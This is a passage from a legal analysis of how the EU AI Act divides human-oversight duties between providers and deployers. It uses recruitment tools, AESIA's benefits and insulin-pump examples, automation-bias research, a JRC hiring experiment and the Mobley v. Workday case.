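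A recruiter who expects to explain decisions may pay more attention, but if a report is required after every override and never after accepting a ranking, the recruiter has a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. Asking for a short explanation in a random sample of overrides and acceptances would remove that difference.

| Condition | What the provider controls | What the deployer controls | Closest wording in Article 26(2) |
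|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Whether the override and stop controls exist and work | Whether recruiters may use them freely and have time to | Authority |
| Access to knowledge | Explanations, warnings, instructions, training material | Whom it appoints and what training they get | Competence, training |
| Self-control | Little, apart from an interface that is not tiring to use | Hours, workload, variety of tasks | Support |
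| Fitting intentions | Very little, though the instructions can warn of role conflicts | Targets, bonuses, how managers react to overrides | None directly, though support may help |

The researchers' overview shows the same imbalance, as its five technical design features affect only power and knowledge. The overview gives reasoned examples and is not presented as complete, so we cannot conclude from it that design never affects attention. Still, a deployer can undermine all four conditions, whereas a provider's design mainly affects two. Article 26(2) is also weakest on the condition in the last row, since an employer could appoint a competent, trained and fully authorised recruiter who does not care whether the ranking is fair.

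### AI literacy and the fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 4 of the Act sets a more general rule on staff knowledge, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus weakened this rule. Under the new wording in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers and deployers do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and created extra burdens, particularly for smaller firms.

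The law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the revised duty as an "obligation of means", which means the employer must make a suitable effort but is not responsible for the result. It could comply by offering a sensible course, even if some employees learned little from it.

Article 26(2) requires an overseer to have the necessary competence and training, and the Omnibus did not change that. An employer that offers an AI literacy course to forty employees can satisfy Article 4 but still breach Article 26(2) if it assigns someone who did not understand the course to oversee its candidate-ranking tool. For now, only the weaker Article 4 duty applies, because the high-risk rules for hiring tools do not start until December 2027.

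*Article 27* of the AI Act also requires some deployers to record their oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use an Annex III system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. According to *Recital 96*, this duty applies to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of certain other listed systems, such as banks and insurers. A city council that uses the ranking tool would have to carry out the assessment, but an ordinary retailer would not.

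One entry in the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the human oversight measures, according to the instructions for use. Before the first ranking, the council would have to consider who will do the second review and how that person will find the time. The council must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results, so the authority can see a plan for a deployer-implemented measure, which the provider's conformity assessment cannot contain. But the entry depends on the instructions, and if they contain only one vague sentence on oversight, the council could write an equally vague entry.

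The Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete by letting deployers refer to or copy from their data protection impact assessment where it already meets one of the obligations. But that document may contain little about how recruiters will oversee a ranking, so authorities should be wary of a cross-reference in place of the oversight entry.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that Member States may exceed, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. If this is right, a Member State could require a more detailed oversight plan from its public bodies, but it could not require the provider to build in an extra control. National legislators who want stronger oversight would then have to impose it mainly on deployers.

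### When the instructions are missing or too vague

If the manual for the ranking tool contains only the sentence "the employer shall ensure appropriate human oversight", the provider has failed to identify a measure, but the employer still has to decide how to oversee the tool.

Under Article 26(2), the employer must appoint a suitable overseer whatever the manual says. To do that properly, it needs to know what the tool gets wrong. Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to ask the software firm, but in practice it will have to. If the firm cannot answer, the employer will struggle to show that the recruiter it appoints as overseer has the necessary competence.

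Beyond that, the Act requires little. There is no procedure to follow under Article 26(1), and the monitoring duty has no basis either, because it also depends on the instructions. The employer may add its own second review, and would be wise to, since discrimination law applies in any case. Such a review changes how people work, not the software, so it should not make the employer a provider, as some changes to a system or its purpose can. But an employer that appoints a good recruiter and adds no other safeguard has probably complied with Article 26.

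However, if the lack of guidance itself gives the employer reason to consider that normal use may create a risk under Article 79(1), it must report this and stop using the system. This arguably applies to an employer that has noticed its recruiters accepting every ranking because nobody told them what to look for.

### When the employer cannot afford the reviewers

The opposite problem arises when the instructions require more oversight than the deployer has staff for. Suppose they require a second person to read each application before the employer rejects it, and the employer receives 4,000 applications and invites 100 people to interview. At five minutes each, the 3,900 second readings take 325 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work, but the employer can spare only one recruiter for two weeks.

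The employer might rely on its freedom to organise its own resources, but Article 26(3) grants that freedom for implementing the provider's measures. The employer may decide who reads the applications and when, and may bring in temporary staff. Cutting the second review to a sample of 900 applications is a different measure, which the provider has not assessed.

The word "appropriate" in Article 26(1) offers a slightly better argument, because it suggests some proportionality. An employer with 20 staff need not have the same internal checks as one with 20,000. But the measures must "ensure" use in accordance with the instructions, and Article 26(1) has no exception for cost. An authority might be lenient towards a small employer that found an equally good substitute, but the text does not entitle the employer to use that substitute.

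The employer can therefore lawfully find the time the procedure requires, use the tool only for vacancies with fewer applicants, ask the software firm to approve a lighter procedure, or not use the tool. If most ordinary customers are in the same position, the firm is also at fault, since Article 14(3)(b) covers only measures that are appropriate for deployers to implement. The firm's fault does not release the employer from the instruction while it stands.

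The 2021 warning concerned instructions that were too lax, but now that deployers must follow whatever measures the manual contains, a cautious provider has some incentive to write instructions that are too strict. Requiring a demanding second review looks good in the technical documentation and costs the provider nothing. When busy customers skip the review, the provider can cite the manual in its defence. Market surveillance authorities could counter this by asking providers for evidence that typical customers manage to carry out the reviews.

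### When following the instructions is unsafe

Suppose the manual tells recruiters to look quickly at each applicant who scores below 30 and then reject them. After a month, the employer notices that almost all applicants with foreign nursing degrees score below 30, including several it would gladly have hired.

Under Article 26(5), the employer must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend the use of the system. The duty applies once the employer has "reason to consider" that use under the instructions "may" result in a risk, so it does not have to prove the fault first. The risk must, however, fall under Article 79(1), which covers dangers to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product. A pattern that shuts out qualified foreign applicants would probably qualify, but a clumsy screen layout normally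 would not.

The Act requires the employer to suspend the whole system, even though keeping the tool and ignoring the instruction about scores below 30 would be safer than following that instruction. Suspension is justified because the employer has found one symptom and does not know what else the same fault affects. Only the provider can look inside the tool, and other customers may be rejecting the same people.

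Suspending a system is harder to defend when stopping it is dangerous. A recruitment team can read applications by hand for a few weeks, but a hospital may have no safe way to replace a system overnight. Article 26(5) makes no exception for such cases. It also has no rule on when the deployer may start using the system again, so a careful employer would wait for a correction or a clear answer from the provider or the authority.

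If a flaw is too small to count as a risk under Article 79(1), the employer should tell the provider and can add its own precautions, such as checking foreign degrees more closely. A precaution is a problem only if it contradicts the manual, because Article 26(1) has no exception for deployers who have a better approach. In that case, the practical solution is to get the provider's written agreement to the change.

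An employer has to suspend use of the system when it has reason to suspect a risk, but an employer that never compares who is rejected with who applied will seldom have such a reason. Failing to monitor could itself be a breach, but that is difficult to establish if the instructions did not include this comparison.

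## A benefits system and an insulin pump: the Spanish regulator's worked examples

The Commission has not yet published its guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, has set out who should supply and who should use each oversight measure. Its human oversight guide (AESIA, 2025) goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and applies the measures to two invented systems, one for awarding public benefits and one for dosing insulin.

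The guide, dated 10 December 2025, came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies put high-risk systems through simulated conformity assessments. The organisers chose 12 systems from 41 proposals, according to an introductory companion guide, also by AESIA (2025). Neither guide is binding. The agency planned to update both after the Digital Omnibus, but the Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged, so the December text on oversight still fits the law.

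### The two systems

The benefits system helps a public administration, which is the deployer, decide which families receive aid. It uses data such as the household's income, education and occupation, and may draw on tax and land registry records. It predicts the family's short-term risk of social exclusion, then determines whether the family qualifies and calculates a range for the amount of aid. It is high-risk under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for assistance.

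The insulin pump records a patient's blood sugar, activity, pulse and blood oxygen, predicts a trend and delivers insulin. It also sends alarms to the patient and the doctor. As a medical device, it is high-risk under Annex I. The deployer is the hospital that provides the doctor with the system.

The two guides differ on how much either system does by itself. In the companion guide, the benefits system directly determines who gets benefits and how much, and the pump delivers insulin automatically. In the oversight guide, an official checks each application and sets the final amount, and a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient refills the pump and administers the dose. The difference matters most for the pump, because one that adjusted its dose every five minutes would make 288 decisions a day for each patient, and no doctor could confirm them all. The pump in the oversight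 guide is closer to a prescribing tool, so the example applies only partly to a device that acts alone.

### The interface and the governance model

The provider builds the interface through which people monitor the system, and the deployer uses it. AESIA wants the interface to suit each group of users. Benefits officials should see in plain language whether awards follow the aid policy, how accurately the system predicts exclusion, and whether it treats similar families alike. Technicians need the same information in technical terms. Families should learn why they received the amount they did, or nothing, and what would have had to be different for the system to accept them. With the pump, doctors see whether the doses are having the right effect, and patients get the kind of explanation their doctor would give at a check-up.

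The accuracy figure is hard to supply because, when a family receives aid and stays out of poverty, the administration can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the aid worked. It would also have to follow up the families it refused, and even then the figure would be rough. This part of a built-in measure therefore depends on data that only the deployer can collect.

The governance model consists of the people, procedures and training around the system. The provider has its own governance model and writes governance guides for the deployer. The deployer adapts these guides to its organisation, which is a clear case of a deployer-implemented measure.

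AESIA illustrates the model only with the pump. The hospital assembles a team to cover treatment, technical operation and risks to patients' health. The team monitors the pump's readings, handles alerts from the device or the patient, and validates doses. Doctors, technicians and patients receive training and are evaluated on what they have learned. The hospital must take particular care with new versions, such as one that changes the timing of doses.

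A benefits office could copy most of this. The general list of people to involve includes business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. The list is open-ended, so the office could usefully add a social worker who knows how the families live.

### Planting errors to test the overseer

To counter automation bias, AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it in tests before launch and as a training exercise, with data and cases like those in real use.

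In the benefits example, the system proposes an amount that does not match the family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the amount as wrong and enter the right range. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and give the correct one.

The exercise requires both parties, because only the provider can make the software produce plausible errors on demand and only the administration employs the officials. It resembles the experiments that Langer and colleagues discuss but is easier to run, since an office could do it in an afternoon with its own staff.

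A good test result is only limited evidence that officials will catch errors in ordinary work. AESIA cites no evidence that practice with planted errors makes people better overseers, and it sets no pass mark. Officials also expect mistakes in a test. If 8 of 40 practice files are wrong, they will check every file closely, but if only one in 200 is wrong in ordinary work, they may stop checking within days.

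The choice of planted errors also matters. Officials can easily catch an amount that clashes with the income shown on the same screen, but if a model slightly underestimates the needs of seasonal workers, each amount it produces looks reasonable. The provider can only plant errors it has thought of, so the deployer could help by suggesting mistakes that its officials have made or seen before.

The mode that plants errors must work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This restriction is plainly right for the pump, and the provider must also make sure that nobody can switch the mode on in a device attached to a patient. The case is weaker for the benefits system, because the software could withdraw a planted error before any payment, and officials who knew that any file might be a test would have a reason to stay alert. But if a technical fault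 stopped the withdrawal, a family would receive the wrong amount, so the restriction is defensible there too.

### Human involvement, stopping and records

AESIA distinguishes two ways of involving a person in the system's actions. With a "human in the loop", someone intervenes in every action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts and someone can reverse the action afterwards. AESIA uses "human in command" for the requirement that, in either case, a person remain ultimately responsible for critical decisions.

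The guidance recommends a human in the loop for both examples and for high-risk uses generally, even where volumes are high. Reviewing actions afterwards can come too late. The pump may already have delivered an overdose, and a family refused rent money may have lost its home before an official looks at the file. The recommendation is stricter than Article 14, which requires that overseers can override an output but not that they approve each one. However, an office that must confirm every award may do so quickly and without much thought.

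Whatever the level of involvement, the system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, alongside a business continuity plan for the process it supports. In a benefits office, officials could go back to deciding by hand, though a backlog would build up. Stopping the pump is harder because a patient who depends on insulin cannot go without it for long, so merely cutting the supply would also be dangerous. Article 14(4)(e), in the European Commission's text, refers to a halt "in a safe state", and for the pump this matters more than speed. The provider would have to build in a fallback, such as a fixed dose that the doctor has set in advance.

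The system also records both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. This goes beyond the express wording of Article 12. Under the article's text, as provided by Osborne Clarke, logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but only remote biometric identification systems must log who verified a result.

The paired record is easy to keep and useful. If officials accepted all 3,000 proposals in a quarter unchanged, their manager should find out why, although the officials may have reviewed the proposals carefully and agreed with them. If they changed 400, mostly upwards and mostly for single parents, the provider has learned where its model may be wrong.

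The following table shows how the work is divided. The guide does not explicitly say who builds the recording function, but in practice it has to be the provider.

| Measure | Who builds or supplies it | Who operates it | Who documents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Provider | Deployer | Provider, in user manuals |
| Governance model | Provider writes guides, deployer adapts them | Each runs its own model | Each documents its own model |
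| Forced-error mode | Provider | Deployer, in testing and training | Provider |
| Level of human involvement | Provider builds the mechanisms | Deployer chooses the level and runs the procedure | Deployer for the level and procedure, provider for the mechanisms |
| Stop mechanism | Provider | Deployer | Provider |
| Record of proposed and final action | Provider | The system records automatically, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls | Deployer for its requirements, provider for the mechanisms |

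The guide lists 32 documents, but none in which the deployer reports how its staff performed in the forced-error tests. An authority could read the provider's manual for the test mode and still not know whether any official had passed. The training evaluation in the governance model would be a natural place for the results.

### Who decides how autonomous the system is

AESIA lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy that suits its use of the system, while the provider has to build the mechanisms that each level requires. Under Article 14(3), however, the provider identifies the oversight measures before sale, and they must be commensurate with, among other things, the system's level of autonomy. The two are difficult to reconcile, because the provider cannot match its measures to a level that the deployer has not yet chosen.

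Recital 73, in the Future of Life Institute's text, gives the provider the same task. The conformity assessment also creates a practical problem. Suppose the provider assessed the benefits system with an official confirming every award, and an administration with a long backlog then switched to automatic decisions reviewed afterwards. The assessment would no longer describe the system in use. In its companion guide, AESIA treats a modification that could affect compliance with the human oversight requirement as substantial. On that view, the deployer's choice of autonomy level could trigger a new assessment.

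There are still good reasons for the Spanish reading. The administration knows its caseload and how much harm a wrong refusal does, and Article 14(3) also requires measures to suit the context of use. If the provider has built, assessed and described both levels, it has identified the measures for each, and the deployer is only choosing between them. Switching levels is not a substantial modification under the Act's definition if the switch was foreseen in the original assessment.

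The guide also seems to assume that the deployer orders the system from the provider. In eight of the 32 documents, the deployer sets out what the system must support, from risk management to cybersecurity. The deployer then checks the result in acceptance tests. With commissioned software, the deployer can decide the level of autonomy before the system is finished, so the provider still has time to identify suitable measures. An administration that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name may itself be the provider, in which case the conflict largely disappears.

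That assumption does not fit a finished product. A hospital buys a pump that the manufacturer has already designed and tested, and the hospital cannot safely decide to stop requiring a doctor's approval for doses.

The guide's reading therefore works only if the deployer chooses among levels of oversight that the provider has assessed and described in the instructions for use. The provider could also set a minimum. For example, it could let the benefits system approve claims automatically at the full amount but never refuse them automatically. An administration could then add human checks but not remove the essential ones. AESIA does not mention such limits, and without them the incentive to choose the least oversight is strongest for deployers with the longest backlogs.

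### Safe design before warnings

The pump's manufacturer must also comply with EU medical device law. In joint guidance with the EU's AI Board, the Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), explains how that law and the AI Act fit together. The guidance is not binding either. It accepts that human oversight can count as a risk management measure, and applies an order of priority that the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises clearly:

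1. Manufacturers eliminate or minimise risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where they cannot fully eliminate a risk, they add protective measures such as alarms.
3. They provide safety information.

Unlike Article 9(5) of the AI Act, this list expressly ranks its steps, so a device manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it may go straight to instructions. If the manufacturer can build in a maximum dose, it must not rely on instructing the doctor in the manual to watch for large doses. The next step is an alarm for low blood sugar, which addresses the danger that remains below the maximum. The manufacturer must also defend these choices to a notified body, an outside organisation that assesses such devices, whereas the provider of the benefits system carries out its own assessment.

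More human control is not always safer. In MDCG's example of robotic surgery, a healthcare professional may have some ability to override the device. But during critical parts of an operation by a highly autonomous device, the design should not allow an intervention that would leave the patient at risk. This conflicts with the Spanish guide's requirement that every system have a means of immediate deactivation. Article 14(4) can accommodate the surgical case because it requires the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". By the same reasoning, a pump could let a patient reduce a dose but not take a second large one within the hour.

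It is uncertain how long both laws will apply to medical devices. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving device law to the part of Annex I where the AI Act applies less directly, but the final compromise did not adopt this, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, had wanted a single pathway through device law (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Under recital 5 of the Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union), the Commission may still limit particular AI Act requirements where product law gives equivalent protection.

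The Commission proposed a separate reform of device law in December 2025. It was still open in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. That month the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

### A pump with no hospital behind it

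If a patient buys the pump privately and no clinic monitors the readings, nobody has a deployer's duties under Article 26. The patient is not a deployer because the use is personal.

AESIA's companion guide is confusing about who deploys the pump. It names the hospital as the deployer, but later describes a fault as endangering the life of "the person responsible for the deployment", which seems to mean the patient. The joint guidance is clearer, because in it MDCG warns against treating "deployer" as equivalent to "user" in device law, which can mean a healthcare professional or a lay person.

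It is therefore unclear who would carry out a deployer-implemented measure, such as a second check of each dose. The patient could do it in practice. But patients sleep, and low blood sugar can cause confusion, so a patient may be least able to correct the pump just after it has given too much insulin. A parent who checks a child's pump at night is also acting privately and has no duties under Article 26.

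The doctor who prescribed the pump is a better candidate for deployer, although prescribing it probably does not, on its own, amount to using it under the doctor's own authority. A practice that follows the readings and adjusts the settings might well be a deployer, as might a company that sells remote monitoring by nurses, or the manufacturer if it ran such a service. In each case, a professional body has taken on a role that the hospital would otherwise have.

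If the pump has no deployer, the manufacturer cannot count on measures under Article 14(3)(b) and has to secure oversight through built-in measures alone, which the words "either one or both" allow. Article 14(1) still requires a design that natural persons can effectively oversee, but it does not require them to work for a deployer. Under medical device law, according to MDCG, manufacturers must also reduce the risks of use errors, with particular regard to the user's knowledge, and consider whether training is appropriate. The private version of the pump would need an interface that a tired lay person can understand, firm limits on doses, and a safe fallback that starts without anyone's approval.

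Instructions for the patient are still useful, but they count as safety information, which medical device law ranks last among the ways to reduce risk. If the pump needs a doctor's judgement to be safe, the manufacturer could instead limit the pump's intended purpose to patients under a clinic's care. It would then have to stop advertising the pump to private buyers.

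## Recruitment software and the recruiter who should correct it

The maker of a privately sold insulin pump has no deployer to rely on, but a firm that sells recruitment software can leave part of the oversight to an employer with trained staff. That oversight only helps if the recruiter notices when a ranking is wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades why people overlook the errors of automated systems, and the employer controls many of the causes they have found. Yet the only provision of the AI Act that names this problem is addressed to the software firm.

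### Who controls the causes of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. There is little in the drafting history to explain why the Act does. A European Parliament opinion warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and called for training as well as safe design. The recitals of the final Act do not repeat the warning.

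Psychologists treat automation bias mainly as a problem of attention. Suspected causes include fatigue, a heavy workload, a complex task, poor training, a confusing interface, and how accountable the person is for the result. The software firm controls the ranking tool's interface and instructions. The employer decides how many applications each recruiter reads, in what surroundings, and whether anyone reviews the decisions with them. The recruiter's conscientiousness also matters. Neither party can build it in, but the employer chooses whom to appoint.

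Suppose two employers buy the same recruitment tool. A recruiter at the first reads 30 applications a day, and a recruiter at the second reads 300. The interface and manual are identical, so the provider has met Article 14(4)(b) to the same extent in both cases, but the second recruiter is much more likely to accept a bad ranking.

Article 26(2), the rule on who may act as overseer, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading it together with Article 14, which would help determine what competence, training and support are "necessary". They argue that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes, because the legislators thought the bias important enough to name. They call this reading plausible, and no court has tested it.

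It works well for training, since a course on automation bias plainly raises awareness, but less well for workload. A recruiter with 30 applications instead of 300 will probably make fewer mistakes but won't necessarily be more aware of the bias. For workload, the word "support" in Article 26(2) is a more direct basis, because an employer that leaves no time to read the applications gives the overseer little support.

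### Whether a warning is enough

The software firm could tell recruiters on the login page that people tend to rely too much on AI, and argue that this enables them to remain aware of that tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement in this way. The wording of Article 14(4)(b) gives this argument some support, because it requires awareness and does not mention reducing errors.

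Laux and Ruschemeier reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that this requirement loses its meaning if nobody checks whether a warning works. They point to more ambitious measures that reformers have suggested to counter racial and gender bias in courts, mainly in the United States: on-screen reminders, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that reveal patterns across many decisions. The firm could build the reminders and records into its tool, but the pace depends mostly on the employer.

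Measures against over-reliance can also go too far. A provider that wants to be sure it complies with Article 14(4)(b) has some incentive to make recruiters distrust the tool, because the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The errors that this distrust causes do not harm the provider. If a distrustful recruiter rejects a nurse whom the tool had correctly ranked third, the employer loses a good candidate and the nurse loses an interview.

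Proving a breach would be hard. One wrong rejection does not establish automation bias, since the recruiter may have read the application carefully and agreed with the tool. An authority would need to examine many decisions, and recreating the office in an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect such cases to depend on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on recruiters' decisions and what recruiters learned about the bias. If the logs showed that a typical rejection took four seconds, an expert would have some evidence of automation bias. But the time stamps exist only if the provider built the logging, and the expert would also need the employer's staffing records to explain them.

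The recruiter's state of mind also matters under data protection law, which already applies. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if it was decisively based on the machine's output, even if a person had real power to decide otherwise. An employer could therefore comply with Article 26(2) of the AI Act by appointing a trained recruiter with full authority, and still be making automated decisions because the recruiter nearly always follows the score.

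### A selection rate of 0.30 against 0.40

Nobody can say that a recruiter relied too much on the tool without knowing what the right outcome was. Laux and Ruschemeier show how difficult this is with a fairness example. The provider of a tool that selects candidates for interview sets itself a threshold that a minority group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men.

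- Selection rate for women: 3 / 10 = 0.30
- Selection rate for men: 4 / 10 = 0.40
- Ratio: 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, or 75%

The women's rate would have to reach 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 to pass, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer may see the same figures and still judge the selection fair.

The employer's objection would be reasonable with numbers this small. Seven interviews cannot be split equally between ten women and ten men. The most even split is four to three, so the ratio can never exceed 75%, and even a perfectly fair tool would fail the test. But if 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied and the rates were the same, the tool would select 300 women and 400 men. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times if both groups had the same prospects. A provider that puts an 80% threshold in its instructions should therefore state how many applications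 the employer needs before calculating the ratio.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the provider's threshold does not bind the employer's overseer. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, so the overseer has to consider EU non-discrimination law, where courts have so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.

If the instructions tell the employer to calculate the ratio every month and to contact the provider when it falls below 80%, Article 26(1) obliges the employer to do both. It does not oblige the employer to treat the ratio as conclusive. Rates of 0.34 and 0.40 give a passing ratio of 85%, but the employer could still face a claim of indirect discrimination if the difference arose because the tool marked down part-time work that has no bearing on the job.

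A recruiter usually reads one application at a time, but a selection rate appears only across a whole batch. The firm would therefore have to build a display of the rates, and the employer would have to make someone responsible for checking it. Even then, a ratio of 75% does not show which application the tool got wrong. Moving a woman up the list solely because she is a woman could itself be unlawful, so the overseer should recheck the rejected applications for a mistaken reason behind the low scores.

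Langer and colleagues write that people overseeing AI in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical and moral reasoning, whereas overseers of autonomous vehicles may need to stay vigilant for long periods. Even if the provider of recruitment software describes its fairness measure in a manual, the employer has to find people who can judge when that measure is the wrong one.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

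The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in Italy and Germany to test whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI system in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. For the hiring part, each person added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending part, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300 through an investment, and chose how much to return to the lender.

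The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy somewhat (from 0.913 to 0.845 in hiring). Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no AI, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. Those with AI also saw how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed,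 not on whether their choices were fair.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory generic one.

This happened although they did not follow either model closely. Even when the overall grades differed by two points, they chose the applicant the AI favoured only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias one might have expected. Article 14(4)(b) does not fit that result well,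 because a recruiter can be wary of a tool, override it often, and still let its bias shift the outcome.

German professionals also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with none, so removing nationality from the software did not stop recruiters from being influenced by it.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) presents the findings as evidence that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone. The generic models favoured men so strongly that, without human involvement, they would very probably have selected far fewer women than the professionals did. The professionals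 seem to have reduced the bias without removing it, and by following the models so loosely they also lost much of the useful advice.

### Which changes made a difference

The experiment gives clearer evidence about the provider's choices than about the employer's, as the table shows.

| Factor | Who normally controls it | How the experiment treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of gender and nationality in the model | Provider | Differed between the two AI groups | It changed which applicants the professionals chose |
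| Warning about discrimination | Mainly the provider | Only the generic group received it | The professionals followed both models equally |
| Display of what raised or lowered a grade | Provider | Both AI groups had it | No comparison |
| Reward for picking well | Deployer | Every group had it | No comparison |
| Training, workload, answering to a manager | Deployer | Did not vary | No comparison |

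The change to the model had the clearest effect, which supports the design-first rule in Article 9(5). Because the software firm had other ways to predict performance, it would struggle to justify leaving gender in the model and asking recruiters to compensate.

The result for the warning is discouraging for any provider that hopes to rely on a notice. The professionals in the generic group knew that the tool took gender into account, could see the minus signs next to "female", and still let it influence them. However, the study did not compare people using the same model with and without a warning, so the warning may have had an effect that went undetected. The warning was also about discrimination, not people's tendency to over-rely on machines.

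The interviews give some idea of the employer's influence. According to *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the project (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), participants generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging the organisation's norms. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and were concerned that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Only 13 volunteers were interviewed, so their answers can suggest causes but cannot measure them. The answers do fit the gap in Article 26(2), which does not require overseers to have fitting intentions, because a recruiter who thinks the company wants a certain type of candidate may see no reason to correct a ranking that favours that type.

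The report recommends guidelines on overriding the AI, a way for users to justify their overrides, data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases, and monitoring of the combined results of people and AI. Most of these measures require work from both the provider and the deployer. For example, the provider can build a screen that shows a recruiter how often she overrides the tool for men and for women, but a manager at the deployer has to discuss the figures with her.

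### What a laboratory task leaves out

The experiment's twelve choices between pairs of applicants take a few minutes, which is too short for participants to get tired or to learn, as they could over several months, that the tool is usually right. Automation bias may well grow with that kind of experience, so its absence in the experiment is weak evidence that recruiters in an office wouldn't show it.

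The job was also unusually simple. It involved adding numbers, so the researchers could measure success by counting correct answers. An employer may need a year to find out whether it hired a good nurse, and it never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done. Participants accepted that the exercise resembled real situations but objected to the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. They also doubted that AI could assess soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview.

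The stakes were also small. Human resources professionals earned about €6 on average, and they had no manager waiting for a shortlist and no colleague who would have to work with the new employee. An employer controls these conditions, and holding them constant was sensible in a study of how people respond to different models. But a regulator cannot learn from the results whether €10,000 is better spent on a clearer screen or on more hours for recruiters.

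An experiment could test the effects of an explanation display and review time together. Half of the recruiters would get the display and half would not, and within each half, some would have two minutes per application and others ten. If the display helped only those with ten minutes, the provider's measure would depend on the employer's staffing, and the instructions for use would have to state how much time it requires. The trial could include planted errors, as in the Spanish regulator's guide.

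### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a dispute over whether the software or the recruiter rejected an applicant has reached federal court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that this raises the question of whether anyone reviewed the applications.

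Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed a legal basis for suing the vendor. The court dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 for failing to show that Workday was an "employment agency". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator, then backed Mobley. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the commission argued that a company functions as an employment agency if its AI rejects or advances candidates before referring them to employers.

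In July 2024, the court again rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let the case continue on the theory that a vendor can be liable as the employers' agent. Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday a task they normally do themselves, deciding which applicants to turn down and which to interview. The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that seem neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. US agencies have long used a four-fifths ratio, much like the 80% threshold above, as a rule of thumb for spotting such harm.

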